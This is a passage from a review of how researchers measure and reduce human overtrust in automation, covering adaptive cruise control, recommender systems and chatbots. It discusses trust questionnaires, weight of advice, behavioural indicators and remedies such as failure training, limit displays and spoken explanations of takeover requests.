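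The scale tracks obvious differences in performance, but overtrust usually involves subtler ones, such as the difference between a chatbot that is always right and one that is right nine times in ten.

Researchers disagree about whether to combine trust and distrust in one score. Jian and colleagues treated them as opposites, because the words people linked most closely to trust were also the ones they thought furthest from distrust (a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems). But that correlation is between words, using averages over groups of people, so it shows that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, not whether someone can feel both towards the same machine. Among Scharowski and colleagues' participants, the correlation between a person's trust and distrust was −0.70. A statistical model with two separate factors fitted their answers better than a one-factor model, although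 its error on a common index was still 0.103, and a good fit should be below 0.06. Scharowski and colleagues accept that the two factors may partly reflect the negative wording of some statements, but they advise against a single total.

A single combined score can hide differences between people. Someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but not to supply references might average 6 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust ones. Reversing the 5 gives 3, and the average over all 12 statements is 4.75. A person with mild trust (4.75) and mild distrust (3.25) gets the same combined score. Separate trust and distrust scores would distinguish these two people, but wouldn't show which tasks the first person trusts the chatbot with.

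Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the survey's original form skews people's ratings upwards. A researcher who took high scores as a sign of overtrust could therefore be mistaking this bias for overtrust.

Other scales divide trust into parts that resemble Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, but these don't match Itoh's types. Körber's 19-item scale, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy". A driver who agrees with that may know exactly what her ACC is for, or may think that it prevents collisions. People may not distinguish the parts of trust until they have used a system. When Cui and colleagues tested their Chinese scale, answers fell into the three expected groups among people who had used a system, but into only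 two among people who had not.

### A scale that claims to measure overtrust

The Overtrust Scale for Recommender Systems has 11 questions about how readily people accept recommendations, such as whether they watch recommended videos that they would never have looked for, and whether they have come to like a genre that didn't interest them before. Totals run from 11 to 77, and a higher total is supposed to mean more overtrust. Miwa, Tsuchida and colleagues (2022), in *Factor Analysis of the Overtrust Scale for Recommender Systems*, analysed answers from a survey of 631 YouTube users.

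The total averaged 35.6 among people who watched YouTube less than daily and 43.1 among those who watched it for at least two hours nearly every day. It also correlated with general trust in the recommendations (0.35) and with the share of videos that people chose from them (0.33).

These results suggest that the scale measures openness to recommendations. A man who has never cared for opera might try a recommended aria and come to enjoy Verdi. His answers would raise his total, even though the system has done what a recommender should do. To find out whether he overtrusts it, a researcher could ask how many of the next 20 recommendations he expects to enjoy, and then count how many he does enjoy. Miwa and colleagues' questions don't measure how good the recommendations are, and their scale has no point at which trust becomes excessive.

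### Asking people what they expect

A knowledge test can measure overtrust more directly because each question has a correct answer. A researcher might describe ten situations and ask drivers whether ACC would brake in each. But researchers usually mark such a test by counting correct answers, which doesn't distinguish overtrust from undertrust. If ACC brakes in five of the situations, a driver who says it brakes in all ten gets five right, and so does a driver who says it never brakes, though only the first overtrusts it. To measure overtrust, the researcher has to count only the mistakes in which a driver expects ACC to brake when it wouldn't.

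A test of what drivers believe about adaptive cruise control (ACC) also needs a "don't know" option. Without one, drivers who have never thought about whether ACC brakes for stopped cars will guess, and about half of them will appear to hold a dangerous belief. Asking drivers what they would do helps too, since a driver who wrongly expects ACC to brake may still brake herself.

Researchers can detect the second type of overtrust by asking people about the system's limits, and the third by asking what the system is for. But to find out whether people misjudge how often the system fails at its proper job, researchers have to ask them to estimate a rate. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale by Schaefer that comes close, in which people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will meet various criteria. Researchers can compare an estimate of 95% with the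 robot's actual performance, which they can't do with a rating of 6 out of 7.

Percentages are awkward for rare failures because few people have a clear sense of the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%, which is the difference between one failure in 1,000 and one in 10,000. "How many times out of 10,000 would the system fail?" is probably easier to answer. The researcher also has to describe the situation, because an estimate for driving in general can't be compared with a failure rate for heavy rain.

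### Two drivers with the same trust score

Two hypothetical drivers, Maria and Jonas, own the same model of car and both average 5.5 on a trust questionnaire. Their adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a gap behind moving vehicles and brakes at up to 0.25 G. Its makers designed it for dry and wet roads but not for snow. A researcher asks both drivers six questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Maria | Jonas |
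|---|---|---|---|
| Out of 1,000 times that a vehicle ahead slows gently on a dry road, how often will the ACC fail to respond? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How often in heavy rain? | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Can you count on it if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop? | No | No | No |
| Can you count on it on snow? | No | No | No |
| Will it brake for a car that is already standing still? | No | No | Yes |
| Will it brake for a fallen tree? | No | No | Yes |

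Maria knows the limits of her adaptive cruise control (ACC) but doesn't realise that rain makes it less reliable. Jonas knows how often his ACC fails but thinks its purpose is to prevent collisions.

For the first type, the researcher can subtract the true success rate from the expected one in each situation, ignore any negative results, and weight the rest by how often the situation occurs. If 10% of occasions are in heavy rain, Maria's score is:

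0.9 × (0.999 − 0.999) + 0.1 × (0.999 − 0.980) = 0.0019

She will therefore meet about 1.9 unexpected failures per 1,000 occasions. Ignoring negative results keeps pessimism about dry roads from cancelling out optimism about rain. For the other two types, the researcher can simply count the wrong expectations.

| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| First type: unexpected failures per 1,000 occasions | 1.9 | 0 |
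| Second type: conditions outside the design in which the driver counts on the ACC | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Third type: jobs the driver wrongly thinks it does | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

A third driver, who answered all six questions correctly, might also average 5.5 on the questionnaire, because this ACC is dependable in most traffic. We therefore can't tell from the questionnaire whether a driver is making a mistake, or which one.

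Adding the three scores together would be a mistake because they are in different units and don't measure danger. If Maria approaches slowing traffic 1,000 times a month, she can expect about two failures she isn't prepared for, though she may well have time to brake. Jonas may come upon a stationary queue only once that month, but his ACC won't respond to it.

### What behaviour can show

People can't always say what they expect from a system, so researchers also observe their behavior. Driving studies commonly measure takeover timing, which is how long a driver takes to brake or steer once the situation calls for it. Itoh's braking index, based on a driver's speed when braking, is a variant of this measure.

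Takeover timing is most informative when combined with a record of where the driver was looking. Suppose two drivers brake very late for a stationary queue. If the eye tracker shows that one watched the queue for four seconds with her foot off the pedals, she was probably waiting for the car to do something. If the other looked up from his phone half a second before braking, he was distracted, and his timing reveals very little about what he thought ACC would do.

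Gaze can help measure overtrust even when nothing goes wrong. A driver who expects her lane-keeping system to work less well on country roads should look ahead more after leaving the motorway. A driver whose glances stay the same may expect the system to work equally well there, or may not have noticed that the road has changed.

Behaviour is hard to interpret because many things besides belief affect it. A driver whose children are fighting in the back seat will brake later than usual, although she hasn't changed her mind about the ACC. People in experiments often do what they think the experimenter wants, which may be partly why so many followed the robot in the smoke-filled building. Someone may also skip a check because it costs more than it would save, like the clerk with the invoices.

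Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. They could make checking easier, for instance by displaying the source next to a chatbot's answer. If people then check far more often but give the same estimate of the chatbot's error rate, they had been skipping checks because of the effort.

Asking for the estimate before the drive will put drivers on the lookout for stopped cars. One solution is to ask half of the participants before the drive and the other half after it. If those asked beforehand brake earlier than the others, the question probably alerted them.

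| Measure | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | No | No | No |
| Overtrust scale for recommender systems | No | No | No |
| Estimates of failure rates | Yes, if the true rate is known | No | No |
| Questions about limits | No | Yes | No |
| Questions about what the system is for | No | No | Yes |
| Takeover timing | A clue, if the system malfunctions | A clue, if the situation is beyond its limits | A clue, if the situation calls for a job it doesn't do |
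| Gaze and checking | A clue, if people check too little | A clue, if they don't check more outside the designed conditions | Hardly |

Papers also differ in what they mean by "overtrust". *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for relying on a system when it would be wrong to do so. Under that definition, late braking can itself be overtrust, whatever the driver believed.

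### Do people rely on what they say they trust?

Trust questionnaires would still be useful for safety if high scores reliably predicted reliance. There is some evidence that they do. Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation they trusted, and Cui and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Payre and colleagues as evidence that drivers who overtrust an automated car can be slower to take over in an emergency.

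In McGrath and colleagues' first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app, then rated their trust in it and their intention to use it. Age, gender, education, general attitudes to trust and the system's described performance together explained 35% to 64% of the variation in intentions, depending on the system. Adding the trust score raised this to between 73% and 88%.

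This apparently strong link is between two sets of answers on the same questionnaire. Someone who has just agreed with "I can trust the system" will naturally agree a minute later that she would follow its recommendation. Participants did not have to get into the car, so the study did not test whether they would act on their answers.

Operators' self-confidence also affects their reliance on automation, as Lee and Moray suggested in 1992. According to Visser and colleagues, they found in 1994 that operators didn't use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A skilled operator might rate the automation 5 out of 7 and herself 6, and work by hand. A novice who rates it 3 and himself 2 may leave everything to it. Someone predicting reliance from the trust scores alone would wrongly expect the skilled operator to rely on the automation more.

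Trust ratings can also change for reasons that have little to do with the system. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after every round. The ratings showed outcome bias, meaning people judged the aid partly by how the round turned out. A person whose rating rises after a lucky round hasn't necessarily changed her estimate of how often the aid is right. But ratings taken only at the end of an experiment, the more common practice, would miss such changes.

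### Language models and tasks with no correct answer

Research on AI advice has mostly measured reliance directly, without asking about trust. The simplest measure is how often people agree with the AI, but this counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice and count how often people switch. If the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

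weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 beans, then sees a chatbot's estimate of 300 and revises her guess to 280. Her weight of advice is the change in her guess divided by the gap between her first guess and the chatbot's estimate, or 80 ÷ 100 = 0.8.

With some assumptions, a researcher can use this number to infer how accurate a participant thinks the chatbot is compared with herself. If her errors and the chatbot's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is σ_p² ÷ (σ_p² + σ_a²), where σ_p is the typical size of her errors and σ_a that of the chatbot's. If she is typically out by 40 beans and the chatbot by 20, the best weight is 1,600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8. So if she weighs advice sensibly, a weight of 0.8 implies that she thinks the chatbot's errors are typically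 half the size of hers. If their errors are really the same size, the best weight is 0.5, and she overtrusts the chatbot in Itoh's first sense.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why the usual measures don't work with language models. A conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects the advice. Someone asking for help with a letter to an estranged sister may keep the model's opening sentence, reject its tone and adopt its idea of whom to blame. Many requests also have no correct answer to compare the result with.

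Proposed alternatives include edit distance, which counts the changes between the model's text and the user's final version. It measures how much the user kept, but the user may have kept a lot because the text was good. Another is to plot how often people rely on the model against how often it is right. If they accept 90% of its answers both in a field where it is right 95% of the time and in one where it is right 60% of the time, their reliance isn't tracking its ability. This could help detect the first type of overtrust, or the second if some of the fields are outside the model's range, but it still requires knowing the correct answers.

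For tasks without correct answers, Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance by outcome. A person overrelies if she relies on the model and doesn't get the result she wanted. They would measure this days or weeks later if necessary, since advice can take time to have an effect.

Under Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, whether someone is overreliant depends too much on luck. Suppose 100 employees follow a chatbot's advice on negotiating a pay rise, and 60 of them don't get one. All 60 would count as overreliant, including those whose employer was about to go bankrupt. Their definition of underreliance avoids this problem because it applies only when relying on the model would have produced the desired result. The definition of overreliance needs a similar condition, such as that the person would have done better without the model.

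One could also measure overtrust here by asking the employees to estimate their chance of success before negotiating. They might say 70% on average, when only 40% succeed. Some of that gap of 30 percentage points may be ordinary optimism. A second group, chosen at random to prepare without the chatbot, might expect 55% and also succeed 40% of the time, a gap of 15 points. The other 15 points in the first group would then come from expecting the chatbot to help when it didn't. This method requires an observable result that the person cares about, but no agreed standard for good advice.

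To see how common overreliance is outside experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. Reports involving overreliance increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and made up a sustained share of the total. But the label covered any reliance without adequate checking, so the count doesn't measure how many of the people involved misjudged the system.

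### Five patterns in how people use a chatbot

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance while people were still working. They recorded how 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, clicked, scrolled, typed, copied and pasted while using a chatbot based on GPT-4. The experimenters had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, and it stood by most of them if a participant objected.

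There were three tasks, each with a 15-minute limit:

- In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. Overreliance was how much worse they did with it.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. Overreliance was the share of 11 planted errors that ended up in the summary.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. Overreliance was the share of 20 planted errors that ended up in the plan.

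After discarding incomplete recordings, Liu and colleagues had data from 62, 70 and 60 people for the three tasks. They cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and had a program group similar ones. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed checks on data held back for testing. Liu and colleagues drew five patterns from the 18 of those that were associated with clearly high or low overreliance.

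| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task | Summary, trip | No distinct pattern | Careful reading of the task page near the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Going back to it for each item, with three or four switches in ten seconds | Reading its answer first, then ranking the items alone |
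| Editing | Summary | Scrolling quickly to an obvious place and pasting a long passage | Small corrections to particular words |
| Pausing | Quiz | Hesitating, questioning the chatbot, then accepting its answer | No distinct pattern |

The copying result partly follows from how overreliance is measured. Overreliance in the trip task is the number of planted errors in the final text, and people who paste more of the chatbot's text will usually paste more of its errors. This number is also divided by the total number of planted errors, including any the participant never saw, so someone who wrote a very short plan would seem cautious even if she believed everything the chatbot told her.

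The pausing pattern is the most interesting for overtrust, because these participants suspected that something was wrong. One reported arguing with the chatbot and said "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues suggest that such people noticed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. But participants were supposed to do the quiz without outside information, so they could consult only their own common sense and the chatbot. Only nine people showed this pattern.

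Liu and colleagues point out that the time limit, low motivation or a lack of relevant knowledge could produce the same patterns of behaviour. A student who pastes in the chatbot's paragraph with three minutes left, for example, may think it is probably full of mistakes. The instructions may also have mattered, because participants were told to use the chatbot and to take the experiment seriously or risk losing some of their $25 payment. Liu and colleagues add that they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

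After each task, participants also rated Jian and colleagues' 12 statements, but the paper doesn't compare these ratings with the number of errors people kept, which would show whether trust and reliance were correlated in these tasks. To detect the first type of overtrust, the experimenters would also have needed to ask participants how many mistakes they expected in the chatbot's answers.

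## Preventing overtrust

A designer can reduce overtrust either by making the system do more or by getting people to expect less of it. The second approach is risky because people may lower their expectations too far. A driver who learns that adaptive cruise control (ACC) does not brake for stationary queues should brake for them herself. If she stops using ACC altogether, she also loses its help in ordinary traffic, where it works well. The drawbacks of a remedy therefore include any appropriate use that people give up.

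### Fewer failures and better warnings

For the first type, in which people think failures are rarer than they are, Itoh considered improving reliability the main task. Suppose a driver believes that her ACC loses track of one lorry in 1,000, when it really loses one in 200. If engineers cut the true rate to one in 1,000, her belief becomes correct even if she never reads the manual, and she doesn't have to stop using the system where it is appropriate.

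Making the ACC more reliable can fail to prevent overtrust if the driver's expectations rise too. After a year in which the ACC never loses track of a lorry ahead, she may decide that it never will. Rarer failures are also harder to notice. Greater reliability doesn't help with the other two types of overtrust. Itoh's simulated ACC never malfunctioned, and four of the twelve drivers still crashed.

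The system can warn the user about any remaining failures, but the user may then overtrust the warnings. In *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002) found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and made them brake later. When an alarm failed to sound, drivers were slow to recognise the danger, and excessive trust in the system caused significant delays.

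Designers can't easily avoid both false alarms and missed failures. Suppose an adaptive cruise control system loses the vehicle ahead in one of every 1,000 encounters, and an alarm detects 99% of these failures but also sounds in 1% of the encounters where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 encounters, it will sound 99 times for a real failure and 999 times falsely. About ten in eleven alarms would be false, so drivers could learn to ignore them. A less sensitive alarm would produce fewer false alarms but miss more failures, and drivers who relied on it would be unprepared for them.

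Designers who display a system's uncertainty don't have to choose between sounding an alarm and staying silent. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built such a display and tested it on 24 drivers in a simulator. A yellow shape on a small screen represented the vehicle ahead. In heavy rain, the radar lost that vehicle for up to about five seconds at a time, and the ACC sped up towards its set speed of 55 mph. The shape faded to grey as the rain got heavier and froze whenever the sensor failed.

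The display made no clear difference to how drivers responded to these failures. However, most drivers relied so little on ACC in the rain that they braked in response to only 46 failures, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The drivers could also see the rain themselves. Such a display may be more useful when drivers cannot see the cause of the trouble, such as a misaligned sensor, but the system can detect it.

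### Training with real failures

A trainer can let people experience some failures instead of describing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students did the same kind of task as in the spacecraft experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, with an automated aid that raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis when something broke.

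The experimenters told everyone that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half the participants, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. All participants then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in training | Warned only |
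|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The warning alone did little, since four out of five people who received only the warning overlooked the first fault that the automation missed. They did about as well as the others on the second, so they had learned roughly as much from one real failure as they would have from training. Training lets people experience that first failure where nobody gets hurt.

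Participants who had seen the aid miss faults during training checked more often for missed faults, but they were no more careful about its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment found the reverse, with wrong diagnoses in training making people check diagnoses more thoroughly but not the alarms. Training would therefore need to include each important kind of failure. This suggests that someone who catches a chatbot in an arithmetic mistake may still not check its references.

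More checking probably helps, but it isn't enough. Participants who spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But one in five of those who followed it had just looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. This fits earlier research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions can't prevent automation bias.

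Failures in training can also make people trust a system too little. If an aid misses two faults in ten during training but only one in 1,000 in normal use, trainees who take the training as typical will waste time on needless checks. Seppelt and Lee saw something similar in their simulator. ACC failures grew worse during the first half of each spell of rain or heavy traffic and eased in the same way during the second. Drivers used ACC less in the second half, although the failures were equally severe in both.

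The effect of a failure on trust may wear off. In Jieun Lee's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which Itoh supervised, failures had relatively small effects on trust in simulated process control, and trust recovered once the machine worked without errors again. A training course might therefore leave people too wary in the first month and too trusting after a year. Telling trainees the real failure rate could help with the early wariness, and refresher sessions could help with the later overtrust.

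### Making limits visible

For the second type, designers can show people where a system's limits are. Itoh's drivers knew that their ACC had a braking limit but could not see how close the system was to reaching it. Seppelt and Lee's display also showed this. The shape on the screen moved down as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank, and grew as the car closed in on that vehicle. Dashed lines marked the point at which the ACC reached its maximum braking of 0.28 G.

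In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked much harder than that, at 0.75 to 0.91 G for up to a second. Drivers without the display had five collisions. Drivers with it had none, and they braked more often and sooner when the ACC reached its limit. The experimenters had told all the drivers the limit, so knowing it wasn't enough to prevent the collisions.

The display didn't seem to discourage drivers from using ACC. When ACC was working normally, drivers with and without the display used ACC for similar shares of the time, averaging about two thirds. This is the pattern one would hope for, since drivers with the display also intervened more when ACC couldn't cope.

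The evidence that the display reduced collisions is weaker than it looks. Seppelt and Lee's test (χ² = 5.0, p = 0.025) treats the five collisions as independent, but if one driver had three of them, they would be weaker evidence about drivers in general. The display may also have worked without changing drivers' beliefs. It showed the gap and the closing speed directly, and it helped drivers keep a steadier distance even when they drove without ACC. An experimenter could test whether the display corrected overtrust by removing it and seeing whether drivers still braked in time.

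A car could instead warn the driver when ACC reaches its limit. In an experiment published by NHTSA, drivers who received such a warning took over effectively. The experiment compared four kinds of warning. The most elaborate combined a visual signal, a sound, a vibrating seat and a pulse of the brakes, and it was the only one with which drivers braked more slowly in severe situations than drivers without ACC. Perhaps they needed time to work out what so many signals meant.

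Itoh's *Deceleration Meter for Enhancing Driver Situation Awareness and Understanding of Functional Limit* (2008) proposes a meter that drivers read after the event, showing the hardest braking of the last several seconds. If the ACC has just slowed the car at 0.22 G and can manage only 0.25 G, the driver can see that the system had little left in reserve, rather than seeing just another success. The meter could work against the ripple effect.

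Itoh tested the meter in a simulator with drivers who also had a collision warning. When the vehicle ahead braked hard and the warning failed to sound, drivers who used the meter did not react late. He concluded that the meter helps manage the risk of relying too much on the warning. But drivers have to look at it, and after hard braking they should be watching the road. It also shows nothing useful about a stationary queue, because the ACC doesn't brake for one.

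A display can also show what the system is doing now. In Itoh's microworld study, some people switched the automation on by mistake. Itoh concluded from the study that designers need to support people's awareness of the current situation. A clear sign that the automation was on might have shown those participants their mistake.

### Explaining limits when they matter

Limits may be easier to respect when people know the reasons for them. In the 2003 experiment by Itoh, Inahashi and Tanaka, people who knew a system's limits and the reasons for them tended to expect less of it than people who knew only the limits. If people know that a sensor becomes unsteady near the limit, for example, they can see why the designers left a margin.

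Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, tested giving drivers reasons for takeover requests in a more realistic setting. Their simulated car drove itself. The driver didn't have to watch the road but had to take over when prompted. The car could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or fog with visibility below 40 metres. All 45 participants read a manual that gave these limits.

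The participants then did 13 short drives with various combinations of fog and bends. In eight of them, the car reached a limit and asked the driver to take over. One group heard only "Take over!" Another also heard the cause, such as "Thick fog". The third heard the cause and, after switching the system back on, a ten-second explanation that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is 40 metres or less.

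On the last drive, the car approached a bend with a 150-metre radius and gave no warning. The system switched itself off, and a driver who did nothing hit the guardrail about a second and a half later.

| | "Take over!" only | With the cause | With the cause and the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on a test of the limits, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the system switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
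| Collided | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The test listed 13 situations, and participants judged whether the system could drive in each. The right answer was "no" for eight, so answering "no" every time would have scored 8. The manual and eight unexplained requests to take over had apparently taught the first group very little more than to answer "no". Hearing the cause improved people's answers but hardly changed what they did on the last drive. Only the group that also heard the reason usually acted in time.

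With groups of 15, a difference at least as large as one collision versus six would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The participants were also aged 22 to 28, had only two limits to learn from experience, and faced the final bend straight after the other drives. Owners who hear the same explanation several times a week may switch it off. Still, the method has an advantage over a manual because it repeats the lesson whenever the driver reaches a limit. Matsuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers soon forgot what they had learned beforehand.

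The final drive tested the second type of overtrust and also whether drivers overestimated the car's reliability by expecting it to always issue a request in time, since the missing request was a malfunction. Knowing the limit protected drivers from both, because they could see the bend coming and didn't need the request.

### Blocking use outside the designed conditions

Designers can also prevent a system from switching on where it isn't meant to work. If a steering system is designed only for motorways, the software can use a map to check that the car is on one. The driver doesn't have to learn or remember the restriction, and it matters much less if she wrongly believes the system works on country roads, because she can't use it there. The Florida jury heard the argument that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot this way.

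Blocking prevents reliance but does not necessarily correct overtrust. A driver may think the restriction is overcautious and look for a way around it. Partial blocking could even make overtrust worse, because she may assume that the system is suitable wherever she can switch it on. The driver in the Williston crash may have made this assumption.

Maps also can't exclude every situation outside a system's range. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford was on a motorway, a suitable type of road, but it was approaching a stationary car too fast for its ACC to respond. A carmaker could block that combination only by capping the speed at which the system works, and drivers would lose it on every fast journey to avoid a problem that arises on few of them. Such a restriction is easier to justify when the system would often fail in the excluded conditions, or when a failure there would probably kill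 someone.

A gentler alternative is for the car to slow down when it reaches the limit of what it can handle, which gives the driver more time. *Safety Compensation for Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, An and colleagues, 2020), which Itoh co-wrote, tested this with 16 people. Slowing the car had no significant effect on how long they took to take over, but it did affect how they braked and how much time remained before they reached the hazard. This approach makes overtrust less dangerous but doesn't correct it, and drivers may come to rely on the extra time.

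### Scenes or functions

The third type, misunderstanding what a system is for, seems to call for teaching, though much depends on what the teacher says. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020), in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, compared two ways of describing the same limits to people who had never used driving automation. The study had 96 participants, with an average age of 56, in four groups of 24.

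Some groups learned about the system's functional limits, for instance that it "cannot recognize static objects on the road". The others learned about scenes in which they would have to take over, such as a motorway lane closed because of objects on the road. The experimenters also varied whether they explicitly said that the system might fail to give an alert. Everyone then drove a simulator through events that included fog, a motorway junction and closed lanes. The system gave no alert for the closed lanes.

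Describing the system to drivers in terms of scenes rather than functions cut unsafe responses from 12% to 5%. Drivers took an average of 2.0 seconds to intervene after learning about scenes and 2.3 seconds after learning about functions. Novices still tended to rely too much on the system even when the functional description came with an explicit warning about missing alerts.

This is a little surprising, because a functional description covers more situations. A driver who knows that the system can't recognise static objects could work out that it will miss a stopped car, a fallen tree and a sofa. But she has to notice the object, classify it as static and draw the conclusion within a few seconds, whereas a driver who has learned the scene only has to recognise it. The danger of teaching scenes is that the list will always be incomplete, and a driver who has learned it may think that the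 system can handle whatever isn't on it.

Work by Matsuo and colleagues suggests a way to combine the two. Their car gave the driver the name of the scene ("Thick fog") when she had to act, and an explanation of the function afterwards, when she had time to think.

Most of this instruction concerns limits, so it addresses the second type more directly than the third. The statement about static objects could help with either. Someone who thinks ACC exists to prevent collisions may treat the statement as a single exception, or may realise that a system with this limit must have a different purpose.

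### Teaching the driver's own job

Chelsea DeGuzman doubted that lists of limits were the right thing to teach, because there are too many to learn and remember. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) also reported a survey in which, among drivers with experience of such systems, knowing more about the systems made no significant difference to how much they trusted or intended to rely on them.

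She therefore made two kinds of training video. One taught the system's limitations, and the other stressed that the driver remains responsible while the system is on. An online study found few differences between them. In a driving simulator, however, drivers who had watched the responsibility video took fewer long glances at a distracting task and took over sooner when a conflict with another vehicle seemed likely. The limitations video did not have these benefits. All of these drivers also had a system that reminded them to watch the road, so the responsibility training helped beyond what the reminders did.

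DeGuzman counted glances away from the road that lasted three seconds or more. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 83 metres in three seconds. Reducing these glances protects a driver whatever type of overtrust she has, because she is more likely to see the queue, the lost lorry or the fallen tree for herself. But it may not correct her beliefs about the system. The four drivers who crashed in Itoh's study were all looking ahead, and at least one expected the ACC to brake. Such a driver needs to know that she must brake for the queue herself.

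Teaching responsibility may therefore help most with the third type if it describes how the work is divided between driver and system. For example, the instruction "You must brake for anything that isn't already moving in front of you" describes the driver's job and, indirectly, what ACC is for. A general reminder to stay alert and take responsibility doesn't explain this division.

The two approaches also differed in their effect on people who had never used driver assistance. In interviews, some of DeGuzman's participants seemed to lose interest in using it after the training on limitations. If the systems make driving safer when people use them properly, training that lists everything that can go wrong might prevent some crashes but cause others by discouraging people from using them.

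### Can an interface correct a mistaken purpose?

In 2012, Itoh left open whether a better interface could correct a user's misunderstanding of a system's purpose or whether only education could, but he thought a system should give clear information about its purpose as well as its limits. Itoh's *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior in transition* (2017) describes a later project that studied education in its first year and information from the interface in its second.

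Itoh's 2012 experiment suggests that displaying a system's status may not be enough to prevent overtrust. The simulated car displayed an icon only while its adaptive cruise control (ACC) was tracking a vehicle. When the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a queue of traffic, the icon should have disappeared, but Driver 11 still hit the queue. To benefit from the display, the driver had to notice that the icon was gone and understand that the ACC would not brake for a car it wasn't tracking.

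A better display might help, such as the stopped cars with a line through them or the words "not braking for stopped traffic". That would probably get the driver to brake, but she might think the system had a temporary fault. An experimenter could check whether the display had corrected her idea of the system's purpose by asking her afterwards whether ACC would brake for a fallen tree.

Matsuo and colleagues' results are more encouraging, although they concern limits rather than purpose. Drivers learned from the interface itself, which suggests that Itoh's two options aren't really alternatives. The interface seems to have worked because drivers heard an explanation soon after the event it explained. A car could explain purpose in the same way. After the driver brakes for a queue, it could tell her that ACC follows moving vehicles and that she has to handle stopped traffic herself. She would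 still need some instruction beforehand, because she would meet her first queue before the car had explained anything.

### Prompts for people who seem to overtrust

A system could prompt its user only when the user's behavior shows signs of overtrust. Permanent warnings become tiresome, and people who trust a system appropriately don't need them. For example, a program that helps an inspector find cracks in photographs of a bridge could estimate how well it performs in poor light. If the inspector keeps accepting its results on dark photographs, where she would do better than the program, it could suggest that she examine the next one herself.

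In principle, this works for the first type if the program has data on its failure rate in each kind of situation, and for the second if it can detect when it is outside its designed conditions. It is less suited to the third, because a program can't easily infer from a user's clicks what the user thinks it is for.

Many of the prompts may go to users who don't overtrust the program. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users overtrust it, and it correctly identifies 80 of them but also flags a fifth of the other 900. It will then prompt 260 people, 180 of whom trusted it about the right amount. Some of those 180 may start to reject good advice. A mild prompt, such as an invitation to look again, would do less damage than one that switched the program off.

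The program's estimate of its own performance also has to be accurate. If the program overestimates its performance in poor light, it will give no prompt when the inspector most needs one, and she may take the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

### Remedies for chatbots

Chatbots have few limits that can be displayed to users the way a braking limit can, so most remedies change the answer itself. Some add an explanation, which users can check for mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

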